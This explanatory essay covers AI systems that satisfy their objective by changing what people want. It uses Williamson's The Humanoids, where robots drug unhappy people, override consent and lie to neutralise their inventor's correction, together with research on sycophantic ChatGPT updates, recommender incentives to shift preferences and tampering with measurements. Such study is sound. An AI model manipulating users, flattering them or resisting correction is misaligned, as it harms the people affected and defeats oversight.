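# AI systems that change people so that their objective counts as satisfied

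## What is the difference between satisfying people and changing them until they are satisfied?

In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* (1949), serialized in *Astounding Science Fiction* the year before, robots have a built-in rule to serve people and guard them from harm. They give unhappy people a drug called euphoride, which takes away the memories and fears that made them unhappy. By the robots' standard that completes the job, although nothing in the patient's circumstances has improved.

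An AI system meant to satisfy people can either change the world to suit them or change what they want. Companies now use people's reactions to train widely used software, including recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, and assistants such as ChatGPT, which are conversational systems based on language models. People's reactions depend partly on what they want, and using the software can change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) starts from this problem. Existing methods for fitting AI systems to people's preferences treat them as fixed, so these methods may reward a system for influencing those preferences in ways people don't want.

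### The basic terms

A care-home kitchen can illustrate the vocabulary. The manager wants her residents to eat well and enjoy it. She can't measure that, so she tells the cook to minimise the weight of food left on the plates, which serves as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what she wants. Minimising leftovers is the cook's objective. For an AI system, the objective is likewise what the designers actually specified, rather than what they hoped it would achieve. The cook's policy is the rule he uses to pick the next meal, such as serving fish on Fridays and custard whenever the potatoes came back. He may have copied it from his predecessor or learned it through a process like reinforcement learning, which means trying things out and doing more of whatever earns a reward. His horizon is how far into the future leftovers count for him. If only tonight's plates count, he is myopic. If the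 manager judges him on the whole year, he has a reason to care what the residents' tastes will be like months from now.

A preference is what a resident wants or ranks higher, and it is easily confused with the evidence for it. Suppose a resident is trying to lose weight but eats the pudding every night. Economists often infer preferences from choices ("revealed" preferences), which would suggest he prefers pudding. Others ask people directly ("stated" preferences), and he may well say he prefers fruit. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes weaknesses in both methods. People choose with limited time and knowledge, they don't always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can change their answers. The paper also cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a person's behaviour alone can't establish both what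 he wants and how rationally he pursues it, unless the observer makes assumptions about what counts as rational. The resident might eat the pudding because he wants it, or because he wants to resist it and fails.

Franklin and colleagues define preference broadly as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. On that definition, the pudding eater has two conflicting preferences. He may also have a view about which of them should take priority. A preference like this, about one's own preferences, is a meta-preference.

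### How people's reactions train the software

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recommender system as a pipeline. The platform removes items that break its rules, selects a manageable number of candidates from possibly billions, scores each one for this user at this moment, and then adjusts the order slightly, for instance to avoid repetition. To produce the score, machine-learning models use past behaviour to predict how likely the user is to click, like, reply or keep watching. In the traditional design, the system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.65 and ranks higher, even if the replies are mostly angry. X's documentation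 of its For You feed describes a similar method, in which a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement and the final score is a weighted combination. X published the feed's code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Whatever the user then does becomes data for later predictions. Platforms know that engagement can differ from preference. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg reported that people engage more with content close to the limit of Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.

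To make an assistant, a developer first trains a language model to imitate good sample answers, then trains it further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in this second stage the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like them. In April 2025 the company released an update that, among other changes, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The small group of users who tried it before the launch had seemed to like it, but their approval was unlikely to reveal the problem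 because people tend to like being flattered. An earlier company post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem partly to relying too much on short-term feedback.

### Four ways to raise a contentment reading

Suppose a machine looks after Arthur, a widower in a cold flat who gets few visitors. Every evening Arthur rates his day from 0 to 10 on a tablet, and the machine's only objective is to raise this measure of his contentment. His average had been 4 for months before the machine arrived, and a month later it is 8. This could have happened in four ways.

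1. Arthur's circumstances have improved. The machine has had the boiler mended and put him in touch with some old colleagues, who come round on Thursdays.
2. Arthur has changed. The flat is as cold as before and nobody comes, but he no longer minds, because the machine has drugged his tea, or has spent the month talking him into the view that visitors are a nuisance.
3. Arthur is feigning. He has noticed that low scores bring attention he doesn't want, so he presses 8. Claypool, the scientist at the centre of Williamson's serial, does much the same when he assures a robot that he will soon be happy enough without the drug.
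4. The measuring device has changed. The machine has altered the tablet so that every press counts double. Arthur is as miserable as he was, and still presses 4.

Feigning and tampering are failures of measurement, because the number no longer reflects how content Arthur is. Better measurement would fix this, such as a second device, a talk with his daughter, or a look at how he spends an evening when he thinks he is alone. Better measurement doesn't help with euphoride, which changes Arthur himself, because the number is correct. Arthur is content, and he sincerely says so to his daughter if she asks and writes the same in his diary. No test that relies only on how Arthur feels now can tell whether the machine altered his wants or mended his boiler.

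Other evidence might show whether a system satisfied a person or changed them until they were satisfied. Someone could read the thermometer or count the visitors. But people in cold flats sometimes come to accept the cold on their own, so conditions that have stayed bad don't prove that a machine changed the person. Someone could also compare what Arthur wants now with what he wanted a month ago, when he would have refused the drug. That requires a record of what he wanted then and a reason to count his old answer against his new one.

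Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that the engagement metrics companies commonly use assign no value to a change in preferences, good or bad. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, so long as the user stayed engaged.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, a service can increase engagement either by satisfying a user's preferences or by changing them. The model represents her preferences as a list of numbers, *u*, and an item of content as another list, *x*. It calculates the value of her engagement with the item by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose her interest in gardening is 3 and her interest in celebrity quarrels is 1, and the service has a handful of gardening videos and an endless supply of videos about quarrels.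 A video purely about gardening scores 3, and one purely about a quarrel scores 1. The service can raise the total by finding more gardening videos (a change in *x*). It can also show her quarrels until her interest in them grows to 4, assuming that exposure affects her that way (a change in *u*). In this example, the total rises further if she changes. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences produce more engagement than others in practice. There may be more content that matches them, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones.

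A machine could also raise Arthur's reading without changing what he wants, by lifting his mood or falsely convincing him that everyone else in the street is lonelier than he is. Carroll and colleagues say that the choice of recommender system influences people's moods, beliefs and behaviour as well as their preferences. Changes to preferences are harder to assess because we ordinarily use preferences to judge whether a service has served someone well. Arthur's daughter can show him that the neighbours are not lonelier, but she can't show him in the same way that his indifference to visitors is a mistake, since a want is neither true nor false.

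### Causing a shift and being rewarded for it

A preference shift is any change in what a person wants that results from interacting with a system. Most such shifts are unintended. For example, a radio station may play jazz simply because it owns many jazz records, and some of its listeners will come to like jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that every recommender policy influences its users' preferences to some extent, and that people's tastes change even without one. They propose roughly approximating how a user's preferences would have developed without a recommender system by how they would shift if she were shown items at random.

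A system has an incentive to change preferences when its score would rise because people's preferences had changed. Suppose the station's owner tries thousands of playlists and keeps only those after which people listen for longer over the following year. Some playlists survive because they are good. Others may survive because they narrow listeners' tastes to something the station can provide cheaply from music it already has. This can happen without anyone at the station intending or noticing it. A rough test is to imagine that a playlist had left listeners' tastes unchanged. If the owner would still have kept it, the change in taste was a by-product; otherwise, the change was part of what the owner's selection rewarded.

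A system's incentive to change people depends largely on how far ahead it optimises. If a playlist's owner judges each song only by whether people stay for that song, shaping the tastes they will have next spring does nothing for the playlist's results today. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender policies have traditionally been myopic in this way, but there is a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, typically by reinforcement learning, which creates an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They also cite earlier work which found that myopic systems can influence users in systematic and undesirable ways.

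It may make no difference to the listener whether the station was rewarded for narrowing her taste or did it by accident, and an accidental shift can even be worse. The distinction matters more for predicting what will happen as training methods improve. The direction of an accidental shift depends on the station's record collection, and better training has no particular tendency to make the shift larger. But if the station earns its reward by shifting her taste, better training should produce the shift more reliably, because training is in effect a search for whatever raises the score.

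Changing people is not wrong in itself. A year of violin lessons can make a child want to practise, therapy for a fear of lifts can stop someone wanting to take the stairs, and friends influence each other's tastes in food and football for decades. Being rewarded for the change can't be the whole problem either, because a therapist earns her living by changing people. Her patients recommend her when they leave more content than they came, often because they have changed rather than their circumstances.

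Franklin and colleagues look for the difference partly in people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone with racist instincts may wish to be rid of them, and helping him do that serves his meta-preference. People also have preferences about how they are changed. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that unconscious influence is wrong because it leaves people with wants whose origin they can't understand. By that standard, learning is acceptable but inducing addiction isn't. The violin pupil and the patient know what the sessions are for. The answer is less clear when a person would have refused a change beforehand but is glad of it afterwards, which is roughly the position of people given euphoride.

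## What does euphoride do in The Humanoids, and who is given it?

Euphoride takes away a person's unhappy memories and fears, along with most of the adult mind. The humanoids, Williamson's robots, give it to the hero's wife and six technicians from his laboratory, among others.

### The novelette, the serial and the novel

Williamson's first story about the humanoids, the novelette "With Folded Hands", appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. A longer story, "...And Searching Mind", ran there in three parts from March to May 1948. Simon & Schuster published it as *The Humanoids* in 1949, according to *Dimension X*, Tangent Online's page on the novelette's 1950 radio version.

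*The Humanoids* is partly a sequel to the novelette and partly a second attempt at it. Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoids by Jack Williamson* places it ninety years after the novelette, yet the robots' inventor is still alive. He is called Sledge in the novelette and Warren Mansfield in the novel. The hero is Webb Claypool in the serial and Clay Forester in the novel. The scenes that introduce euphoride are in the first part of the serial, where he is Claypool.

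### What the humanoids are for

On the planet Wing IV, Sledge discovered a fictional force called rhodomagnetics, which led to a war that ruined the planet. Out of guilt, he built the humanoids to keep the peace. They were meant to look after people, and nobody was supposed to be able to exploit them for their own ends. He gave them the Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm", which each humanoid wears on a yellow plate on its chest. A single brain on Wing IV runs them all. When Underhill, the robot salesman at the centre of the novelette, finds an unfamiliar humanoid in his office, it already knows his name because another one read his business cards the day before.

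The directive doesn't mention happiness, but one humanoid tells Underhill that they exist to increase people's happiness and safety, and one in the serial says that their function under the directive is to cure unhappiness. They evidently count unhappiness as a kind of harm. This makes the directive far more demanding than it looks, because somebody is always unhappy about something, even when nobody is in physical danger.

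The humanoids mostly ignore the order to obey. They arrive in Underhill's town offering a free trial in every home, with a booklet that shows a woman toiling at a stove and then lounging while a humanoid waits on her. They ask Underhill to sign over his business, which sells an older and clumsier kind of robot. When he refuses, one tells him that he has no choice, because people no longer need to look after themselves. Within a day humanoids are delivering his stock and helping the police direct traffic. One evening he whistles as he mends the screen on his kitchen door, and the next evening a humanoid opens that door for him and tries to take his hat.

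### A telescope and a game of chess

Claypool has more to lose than Underhill. He runs a secret weapons project at Starmont, a mountain observatory, on a planet that expects war with its neighbours. Williamson (1949) makes this a hard life in *Humanoids*. Claypool has ulcers, feels unequal to his responsibilities and walks back to his laboratory like a prisoner whose parole is over. His six technicians sleep in the building, eat in their own mess hall and leave only in pairs. He can't give the project up, though a machine that measured only his contentment would have had good reason to close it.

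In the serial he comes home after months away and finds that the humanoids have replaced the observatory with a villa. The telescope had cost him most of his private fortune, and he had meant to spend his last years exploring distant galaxies with it. He orders the humanoids to put it back. The one with him refuses, because he might hurt himself on broken glass, electric currents or photographic chemicals. It tells him to forget his scientific interests and suggests that he take up chess.

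The humanoids are already asking Claypool to want something else before anyone mentions a drug. They readily grant wishes that carry no risk. The walls of the villa will glow in any colour he likes, and the views in the hall will change at a word. But the humanoids look very hard for danger, and they can find it in much of what people care about. Once they have ruled out the telescope he wants, they can only make him happy with something he doesn't yet want, so he has to change.

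The humanoid objects to more than the danger of broken glass. It says that knowledge of any kind seldom makes people happy, and that people have used science to attack Wing IV. Claypool hopes for a moment that the humanoids have replaced his telescope with some compact new instrument, and machines that can fly between stars could presumably build one with no sharp edges. But that would not resolve the objection, because the humanoid considers the knowledge Claypool wants from a telescope unsafe.

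### Ruth in the toy room

Claypool asks where his wife is. The humanoid says she is in the new toy room, and that when the humanoids told her he was home, she asked who he was.

It then explains that Ruth had worked at the observatory and had told the humanoids she was happy there and loved the work because she did it for Claypool. The humanoids closed the observatory. A few days before Claypool's return, a humanoid on watch in her bedroom saw her crying when she should have been asleep. They asked her why, and she said that she had been afraid for many years of growing old and losing her looks, and that she was also afraid of Claypool coming home. The humanoids then gave her euphoride.

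Claypool finds his wife sitting on the floor, smelling strongly of perfume and building a tower out of soft plastic blocks. The humanoids have dyed her hair blonde, and she looks as young as she did on their honeymoon. She talks like a small child and struggles to remember his name. When she reaches out to him, she knocks the tower over and looks upset. A humanoid gathers up the blocks and she starts building again, having already forgotten that Claypool is there.

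Euphoride hasn't stopped Ruth from wanting things, since she wants the tower up and minds when it falls. But her wants are now easier to satisfy. She used to want her youth back and work that she could do for her husband, and the humanoids wouldn't give her the work. Now she wants some blocks within reach, which a robot can arrange in a few seconds. The humanoids have given her wants that they can meet, much as the radio station narrows its listeners' tastes to the records it already owns.

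In the serial, Ruth is afraid of age. She doesn't complain of boredom, though some summaries of the novel say she does. The difference affects how much of her unhappiness the humanoids caused. Boredom would be entirely their doing, since they took away the things there were to do, but she feared age long before they arrived. She lived with that fear happily enough while she had her work. The humanoids took the work away, then treated the distress that remained as a fault in her.

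In one respect, euphoride does give Ruth what she wanted. The humanoid claims that it stops the wear caused by stress and effort and triples a person's lifespan. Ruth dreaded ageing, so she might have been glad of that, and a drug that did nothing else would have satisfied her wish instead of removing it. But by the humanoid's account, people who take euphoride age slowly because they no longer strain or worry, so the long life may not be possible without the forgetting. Ruth also doesn't remember her wish, so she can hardly enjoy having it fulfilled.

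Claypool asks whether Ruth requested the drug, and the humanoid tells him, "No request was necessary." The humanoids drugged her without consulting her, although she was able to say what she wanted. Before that, she had helped them plan the villa and had picked the paintings for her husband's room because she thought he would like them.

The humanoid also denies that it has hurt Ruth. It says the drug does not injure her mind but merely protects her from her memories, and that she no longer needs memory because the humanoids can shield her from every want. Ruth can indeed get by without a memory, but only because the humanoids have taken over everything she used it for, and they do not count its loss as harm.

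### What happens when Claypool objects

Claypool demands that they bring her back. The humanoid answers that if the situation distresses him too much, he may have to take euphoride as well. He swings a fist at its head, misses and stumbles, and it catches him before he falls.

The humanoid doesn't punish Claypool for this. It says its only function is to aid people, and a humanoid that stops Underhill for driving through a red light tells him much the same. Claypool, by now very frightened, insists that he will soon be happy enough and doesn't need the drug. The humanoid replies that this decision is its responsibility, but it will try to help him find happiness without euphoride.

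The humanoids are more patient here than their treatment of Ruth would suggest. They don't drug everyone who frowns, and they don't immediately drug even someone who attempts an assault. But Claypool can't refuse euphoride. An angry objection counts as distress, which the drug treats, while the humanoid will listen to a calm objection but still make the decision itself, however good his argument is. Since only his mood makes a difference, it is sensible for him to look cheerful.

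Forester tries to seem content. He grins at the humanoid and pretends to study a picture on the wall. When it remarks that he seems uneasy, he says he is a little tired. It snatches a cigar from his lips, and he agrees that perhaps he has been smoking too much. When it mentions the paintings Ruth chose for him, his eyes fill with tears and he blows his nose to hide them. Meanwhile, he is working out how to reach a hidden vault and fire a missile at Wing IV.

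Ruth lost her memory to euphoride after she told the humanoids honestly why she was crying, while Claypool has kept his by lying to them. Other people living under the humanoids would have reason to lie too, and the more of them did, the less the humanoids would know about how anybody felt. The humanoids keep a watcher in the bedroom and have senses sharper than human sight, but people threatened with the drug learn to act happy in front of them. The humanoids therefore miss the one fact that bears on their own survival, which is that Claypool, with his sickly smile, wants to destroy them.

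A gentler policy would have served the humanoids' own purpose better. If Claypool could have said that he hated what they had done to his wife without risking his own mind, they would have learned something true about him. They might also have had to act on it, for example by leaving the next person's memory alone.

### The six technicians

Claypool asks what became of the six young men who worked at the project. The humanoid says they appeared unhappy about leaving it, so all of them had to take euphoride. Now they have forgotten the project and appear quite happy.

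As far as anyone reports, these men were untroubled until the humanoids made them leave their work. Leaving made them unhappy, and the humanoids treated the unhappiness they had caused by using euphoride to erase the men's memory of what they had left. Letting the men stay would have been simpler, but the humanoids had already decided that the work was unsafe, and they never treat the men's unhappiness as evidence against that decision.

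All six technicians at Starmont are miserable when the humanoids close their project. The closure may be bad for them, but the humanoids consider only the possibility that something is wrong with the technicians. Euphoride makes it easy to keep that view because it removes the technicians' unhappiness, which was the evidence against it. A humanoid that later reviewed its record at Starmont would find that closing the project had worked out well for everybody.

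The drug also removes potential opponents of the humanoids. Claypool badly needs helpers to reach the missiles, but the six most likely candidates no longer remember that the project existed. Nothing in the humanoid's answer suggests that it drugged them for that reason. But the people who most dislike the humanoids' rule tend to be the unhappiest under it, so a policy of curing unhappiness will remove opponents even if no one intends it to.

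### Ironsmith's defence of the drug

Frank Ironsmith, a young mathematician from Starmont's computing section, has stayed behind, and the humanoids let him do things they forbid to everyone else. He rides a bicycle with no escort and takes both hands off the bars to light his pipe. They have also left his shabby wooden building and its old calculating machines alone. Claypool is so startled that he takes Ironsmith for a humanoid in disguise, until he remembers that Ironsmith has met people whose psychic powers would have exposed one.

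Ironsmith tells Claypool to relax and trust the humanoids. He says euphoride is "a very fortunate solution" for people who can't find happiness any other way. Claypool calls it "murder of the mind".

Ironsmith has a reasonable case. He used to work as a sort of human calculator, and now the humanoids do the routine sums while he follows his own ideas. Most people have done work they would gladly hand to a machine. He also argues that Claypool can avoid the drug by accepting the humanoids and building a life that fits the directive, since he can still research the mind even though the observatory is gone. On this view, euphoride is a last resort for people whom nothing else can help. Such people exist outside fiction, and some of them might well choose a drug that makes them forget.

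But euphoride was not the only thing that could help the technicians. They had been content enough with their project to grieve when they lost it, as Ruth had been with the observatory. "Any other way" has to mean any other way that the humanoids still permit, and they permit very little. Ironsmith is also a poor judge of how well people can live within those limits, because he is not subject to them. He has his pipe, his bicycle and his mathematics, as well as a chessboard that he wasn't told to make do with. He later turns out to have been helping the humanoids build a second, more powerful brain.

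Claypool's word "murder" is an overstatement in one way, since Ruth is alive and still dimly knows him, but it captures something that "happy" leaves out. If the humanoids had killed Ruth and put a contented child in the toy room, they could still have reported that the fear was gone and the occupant was smiling. A humanoid that considers only the occupant's mood has no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

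The humanoids make their best argument with a picture in the hall. It shows a red desert with what look like huge eroded boulders, which the humanoid explains are the ruins of a city. Half a million years ago its builders released energies they couldn't control and destroyed themselves before the humanoids could reach them. Claypool can't easily dismiss this, because his own government has been building rhodomagnetic missiles under his direction. He decides that the dead race was lucky. A less desperate person might answer that the picture is a good reason to confiscate missiles but no reason for what happened to Ruth.

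### The rebels' amendment

Claypool eventually joins a band of psychic rebels who plan to travel to Wing IV and rewrite the Prime Directive. Monsen (2007), in *The Humanoids*, quotes the clause they want to add, which would forbid the humanoids from serving or defending anyone except at that person's command, or from restraining anyone against his will.

Under that wording, Ruth would have received euphoride only if she asked for it, and Claypool could have smoked his cigar and sent his escort away. The amendment ranks "obey" above "guard from harm", roughly the reverse of how the humanoids behave. It would protect people less well from decisions they make at a bad time. A grieving man could order the drug and, a day later, be unable to regret it. The amendment would also do little to protect someone whom the humanoids had first talked into wanting the drug. The rebels never get it installed,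 and the humanoids finally alter the hero too. Readers have interpreted this ending in opposite ways.

### Sledge's operation

In the novelette, the humanoids use surgery the way they later use euphoride. Sledge is an old man with a bad heart who has been running from his own machines for nearly fifty years. He lodges with Underhill's family, and the two men build a device to switch off the Prime Directive from a distance, but it doesn't work. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, the humanoids then force him to accept medical care. When Underhill visits him in hospital, Sledge is healthier, and the humanoids say a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. Sledge remembers nothing of his former life and says he is happy.

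Ruth and Sledge both lose the memories that troubled them, and both are cheerful afterwards. The humanoids have to lie about Sledge, because he was right that he had built them. Underhill has heard the history from Sledge and helped with the device, so he can see that the tumour story is false. But Ruth was afraid of growing old and now she isn't, and the humanoid truthfully tells Claypool that the drug did this, so he has no false statement to expose.

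The tumour story goes further than the threat to Claypool. The humanoid treats Claypool's distress as something that may need attention if it gets worse, but the humanoids announce that Sledge's opposition was an illness all along. The operation ends his opposition, and their explanation means nobody has to consider whether he was right about the Prime Directive. Sledge also had the best chance of repairing the humanoids, and after the operation he doesn't know that he made them.

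He had wanted machines that nobody could exploit, because he had seen what people did with his last discovery. His fate makes that choice look worse than it must have seemed at the time. The humanoids make no exception for their inventor, and a machine that resists everyone who might misuse it will also resist someone who wants to correct a mistake, unless it can tell the two apart.

### What Williamson meant by it

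In an interview published in *Science Fiction Studies* in July 1991, Williamson said he wrote the novelette right after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb was on everyone's mind. He worried that people might build things with the best intentions and find, much later, that the results were disastrous. In his notes for the story, he described its theme as a perfect machine that would prove perfectly destructive.

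He said he noticed a more personal source only when he looked back. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Sonora, Mexico. The place terrified his mother, so his father built a crib to keep him safe, and she apparently left him in it long after he needed to be crawling on the floor. He felt overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. Ruth's toy room, with its soft blocks and the nursery animals on its walls, may draw on that crib.

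Monsen, who reviewed the novel for a libertarian newsletter, sees a political target in it and compares the humanoids to people who regulate others for their own good, as with seat-belt and dietary laws. The comparison fits the cigar better than the drug. A driver who resents having to wear a seat belt can keep resenting it while he wears it, and he can vote against the people who required it. Euphoride would remove his resentment, and with it his reason to vote against them.

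The novel also has a reputation among people who study artificial intelligence, though the best-known evidence for this is second-hand. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, a friend of Williamson's, told the story in his introduction to *The Best of Jack Williamson* (1978). Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had asked to meet Williamson some years before. By Pohl's account, Minsky told Williamson that *The Humanoids* was the best nontechnical description yet written of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate. The remark, as Pohl reports it, is about the machines in general and does not mention euphoride. According to a note about the author in Williamson's 1980 sequel, *The Humanoid Touch*, MIT was still teaching the novel to graduate students in artificial intelligence as an example of where computer science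 might lead.

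## Why would a system built to please people change them instead?

The humanoids give Ruth euphoride after ruling out almost everything else that would have made her happy. A recommender system doesn't follow a plan like this, but it can also change people, because it scores higher when they have certain preferences.

In reinforcement learning, the "state" is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board, which every move changes. For a system that chooses items for a feed, the state includes the reader, because what she clicks depends on what she wants. If the items can change what she wants, choosing them can change the state just as a chess move does. The usual mathematics does not mark her preferences as something the system should leave alone.

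### Joan's clicks

Suppose a reader called Joan starts in state N, in which she likes a bit of everything. Her feed has varied items, which cover gardening, music and local news, and narrow items, which are all about celebrity quarrels. Joan clicks on half of the varied items, so each earns 0.5 clicks on average, and they leave her in N. In N she clicks on only three in ten narrow items, but seeing one moves her permanently to state C, in which she wants quarrels and clicks on nine in ten.

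| Steps the system counts | Varied items earn | Narrow items earn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.4 |

A myopic system counts only the first row, so it shows varied items and leaves Joan as she is. A system that adds up even two steps scores higher by changing her, because the narrow course scores 0.2 lower on the first step but 0.4 higher on every later one.

Designers often use a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon. With a factor γ, the next reward counts γ times as much as the present one, the reward after that γ² times, and so on without end. Changing Joan then gains 0.4 × γ/(1 − γ) in total, which exceeds the loss of 0.2 when γ is above one third. A factor of one third is very short-sighted, since a reward four steps away counts for about 1% of a reward now.

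Realistically, changing Joan would take more than one item. If it took five, the system would give up 1.0 before gaining anything, but it would still come out ahead over eight steps. The system would also gain from a temporary change. If Joan returned to N after each step in C, narrow items would alternately earn 0.3 and 0.9, averaging 0.6, which is still more than 0.5.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves a general version of this. The theorem covers settings with two sets of preferences, no randomness, and an action that irreversibly moves the person from the first set to the second. If the system can average more reward per step after the change than it could without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. For Joan, the average is 0.9 after the change and 0.5 without it.

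The theorem applies no matter how much the person would mind. In one of the paper's examples, a man called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories so much that the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gains 100 points for each later one, and a system that looks at least three steps ahead will show them to him. In all these calculations, each item's score depends on what the person wants when he sees it. Scoring by what he wanted at the start can reverse the result, and deciding which result should count is hard.

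Two letters describe a person only crudely. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also treats preferences as state variables that a system's actions influence, but it gives each person four layers of them: momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of who they are, and abstract values. Joan's momentary wants could move to C while she still thought of herself as a gardener who wastes her evenings, and the feed's score would be the same. The paper also reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. This suggests that feeds could most easily change people's preferences on matters they hadn't thought much about.

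### When the change is a by-product

If narrow items instead earn 0.55 in N and everything else stays the same, the myopic system compares 0.55 with 0.5 and shows Joan a quarrel, which moves her to C. It would have made the same choice if quarrels had no effect on her, because the 0.55 doesn't depend on changing her and the 0.9 it will earn on later steps played no part in the choice.

A myopic system gets no reward for changing Joan, but it may still change her. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a policy trained with reinforcement learning made users' preferences converge on a single point, and a myopic policy did the same to a lesser degree.

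A by-product can also reduce the system's own clicks over time. Suppose one quarrel leaves Joan so fed up that she then clicks on only two items in ten, whatever the feed shows her. The myopic system still provokes the quarrel, because it counts only the 0.55 expected clicks from that step. A system that counts ten steps would compare a total of 2.35 expected clicks with 5.0 from varied items, and would stick to varied items. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives clickbait as an example, since it raises clicks today but reduces the user's trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon therefore removes some reasons to change people and adds others, so a designer can't choose a safe horizon without knowing how the items change people.

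### How a causal influence diagram marks the incentive

A causal influence diagram can distinguish a system that gains from changing a user from one that changes the user by accident. It has nodes for the system's decision, its score and whatever else matters, with arrows from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes a diagram of a feed that chooses posts to maximise clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because interesting posts attract clicks. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions after reading, and a third runs from those opinions to the clicks.

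They prove a simple test for diagrams with a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when arrows lead from the decision, through that variable, to the score. Joan's opinions after reading pass this test, but her initial opinions fail it because no post can change them, even though they affect her clicks. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that an earlier definition overstated incentives by including events the agent couldn't bring about.

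The test detects what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. They define it by comparing the expected score of a system that follows an optimal policy with the score it would expect if the variable took the value that some other decision would have given it, while everything else went on as before. If the two scores differ for every optimal policy, the system has an incentive to control that variable.

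With the original numbers, a system that counts two steps shows Joan two quarrels and scores 1.2. Suppose it still shows her two quarrels, but at the second she has the tastes she would have had after a varied item. She is then still in N, so the second quarrel adds only 0.3 and the total drops to 0.6. Half the original score came from changing her. The myopic system, with quarrels at 0.55, counts only the first click. Altering Joan's later tastes leaves its score at 0.55, because no arrow runs from those tastes to that click. That system therefore has no incentive to change her, although she still ends up in C. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their definition excludes side effects.

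The comparison also reveals an incentive to change Joan when the system would show her quarrels anyway. A system that counts ten steps, with quarrels at 0.55, earns 8.65, but it would earn only 5.5 if Joan stayed in N. The other 3.15 comes from changing her. Varied items would earn 5.0, so the system would show quarrels even to someone it couldn't change. The rough test for the radio station's playlists, which asked whether the owner would have kept a playlist anyway, would therefore misclassify this change as a by-product, with no incentive behind it.

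*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a broader definition, under which a system has an incentive whenever every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. Even the myopic system meets this definition when quarrels earn 0.55. The broader definition is more useful for predicting whether Joan will change. A designer can use the narrower one to judge whether it would help to stop rewarding the change. In the myopic case it wouldn't, because the system never received a reward for it.

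The arrows have no numbers, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so a diagram can't show which incentives are stronger. The same diagram fits Joan whether she clicks on 90% of quarrels in C or 52%, and at 52% changing her wouldn't bring more clicks even over ten steps. Whoever draws the diagram also has to know which arrows belong in it, including the crucial one from what Joan sees to what she wants. When the diagram is right, it suggests a remedy. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) trains an agent on an objective that excludes effects running through a "delicate" part of the state.

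This work on incentives has dealt with only one agent making one decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) introduces diagrams for several agents, which are meant to remove that limit. Joan probably reads more than one feed. If one feed gives up 0.2 to move her to C, another may get the 0.9, so competition could weaken the incentive to change her.

### A reader with a horizon of her own

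Joan has only clicked so far, whereas *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives users a strategy. Some of these users act against their own interests, such as someone who keeps watching videos she doesn't value. The model addresses whether a user can resist the system, but it isn't about euphoride, because the system hasn't changed what these people want.

In the model, a user decides how readily to engage with each kind of content, and the algorithm bases its recommendations on the behavior it observes. When people like her are a small part of the audience, her best strategy is to engage either fully or not at all. If she engages fully, the algorithm can't distinguish her from those who really want the content, so it keeps recommending it. If she never engages, it recommends that content at most once.

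If Joan looks far enough ahead, she steers the algorithm towards her interests; otherwise, it brings her into line with its own objective. She could therefore resist even a far-sighted feed, but she would have to ignore tonight's quarrels to improve what it shows her next month, and keep doing so even when she is tired.

### How training can uncover a hidden incentive

A system may have an incentive that it never learns to exploit. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. With quarrels at 0.3, a feed has an incentive to move Joan to C, and making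 the feed myopic is one way to hide that incentive. The paper investigates what might reveal such an incentive again.

"Auto-induced distributional shift" means that an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A system that predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard changing the users as cheating in many cases, including news recommendation. But the performance measure specifies only the result, so it can't rule that method out.

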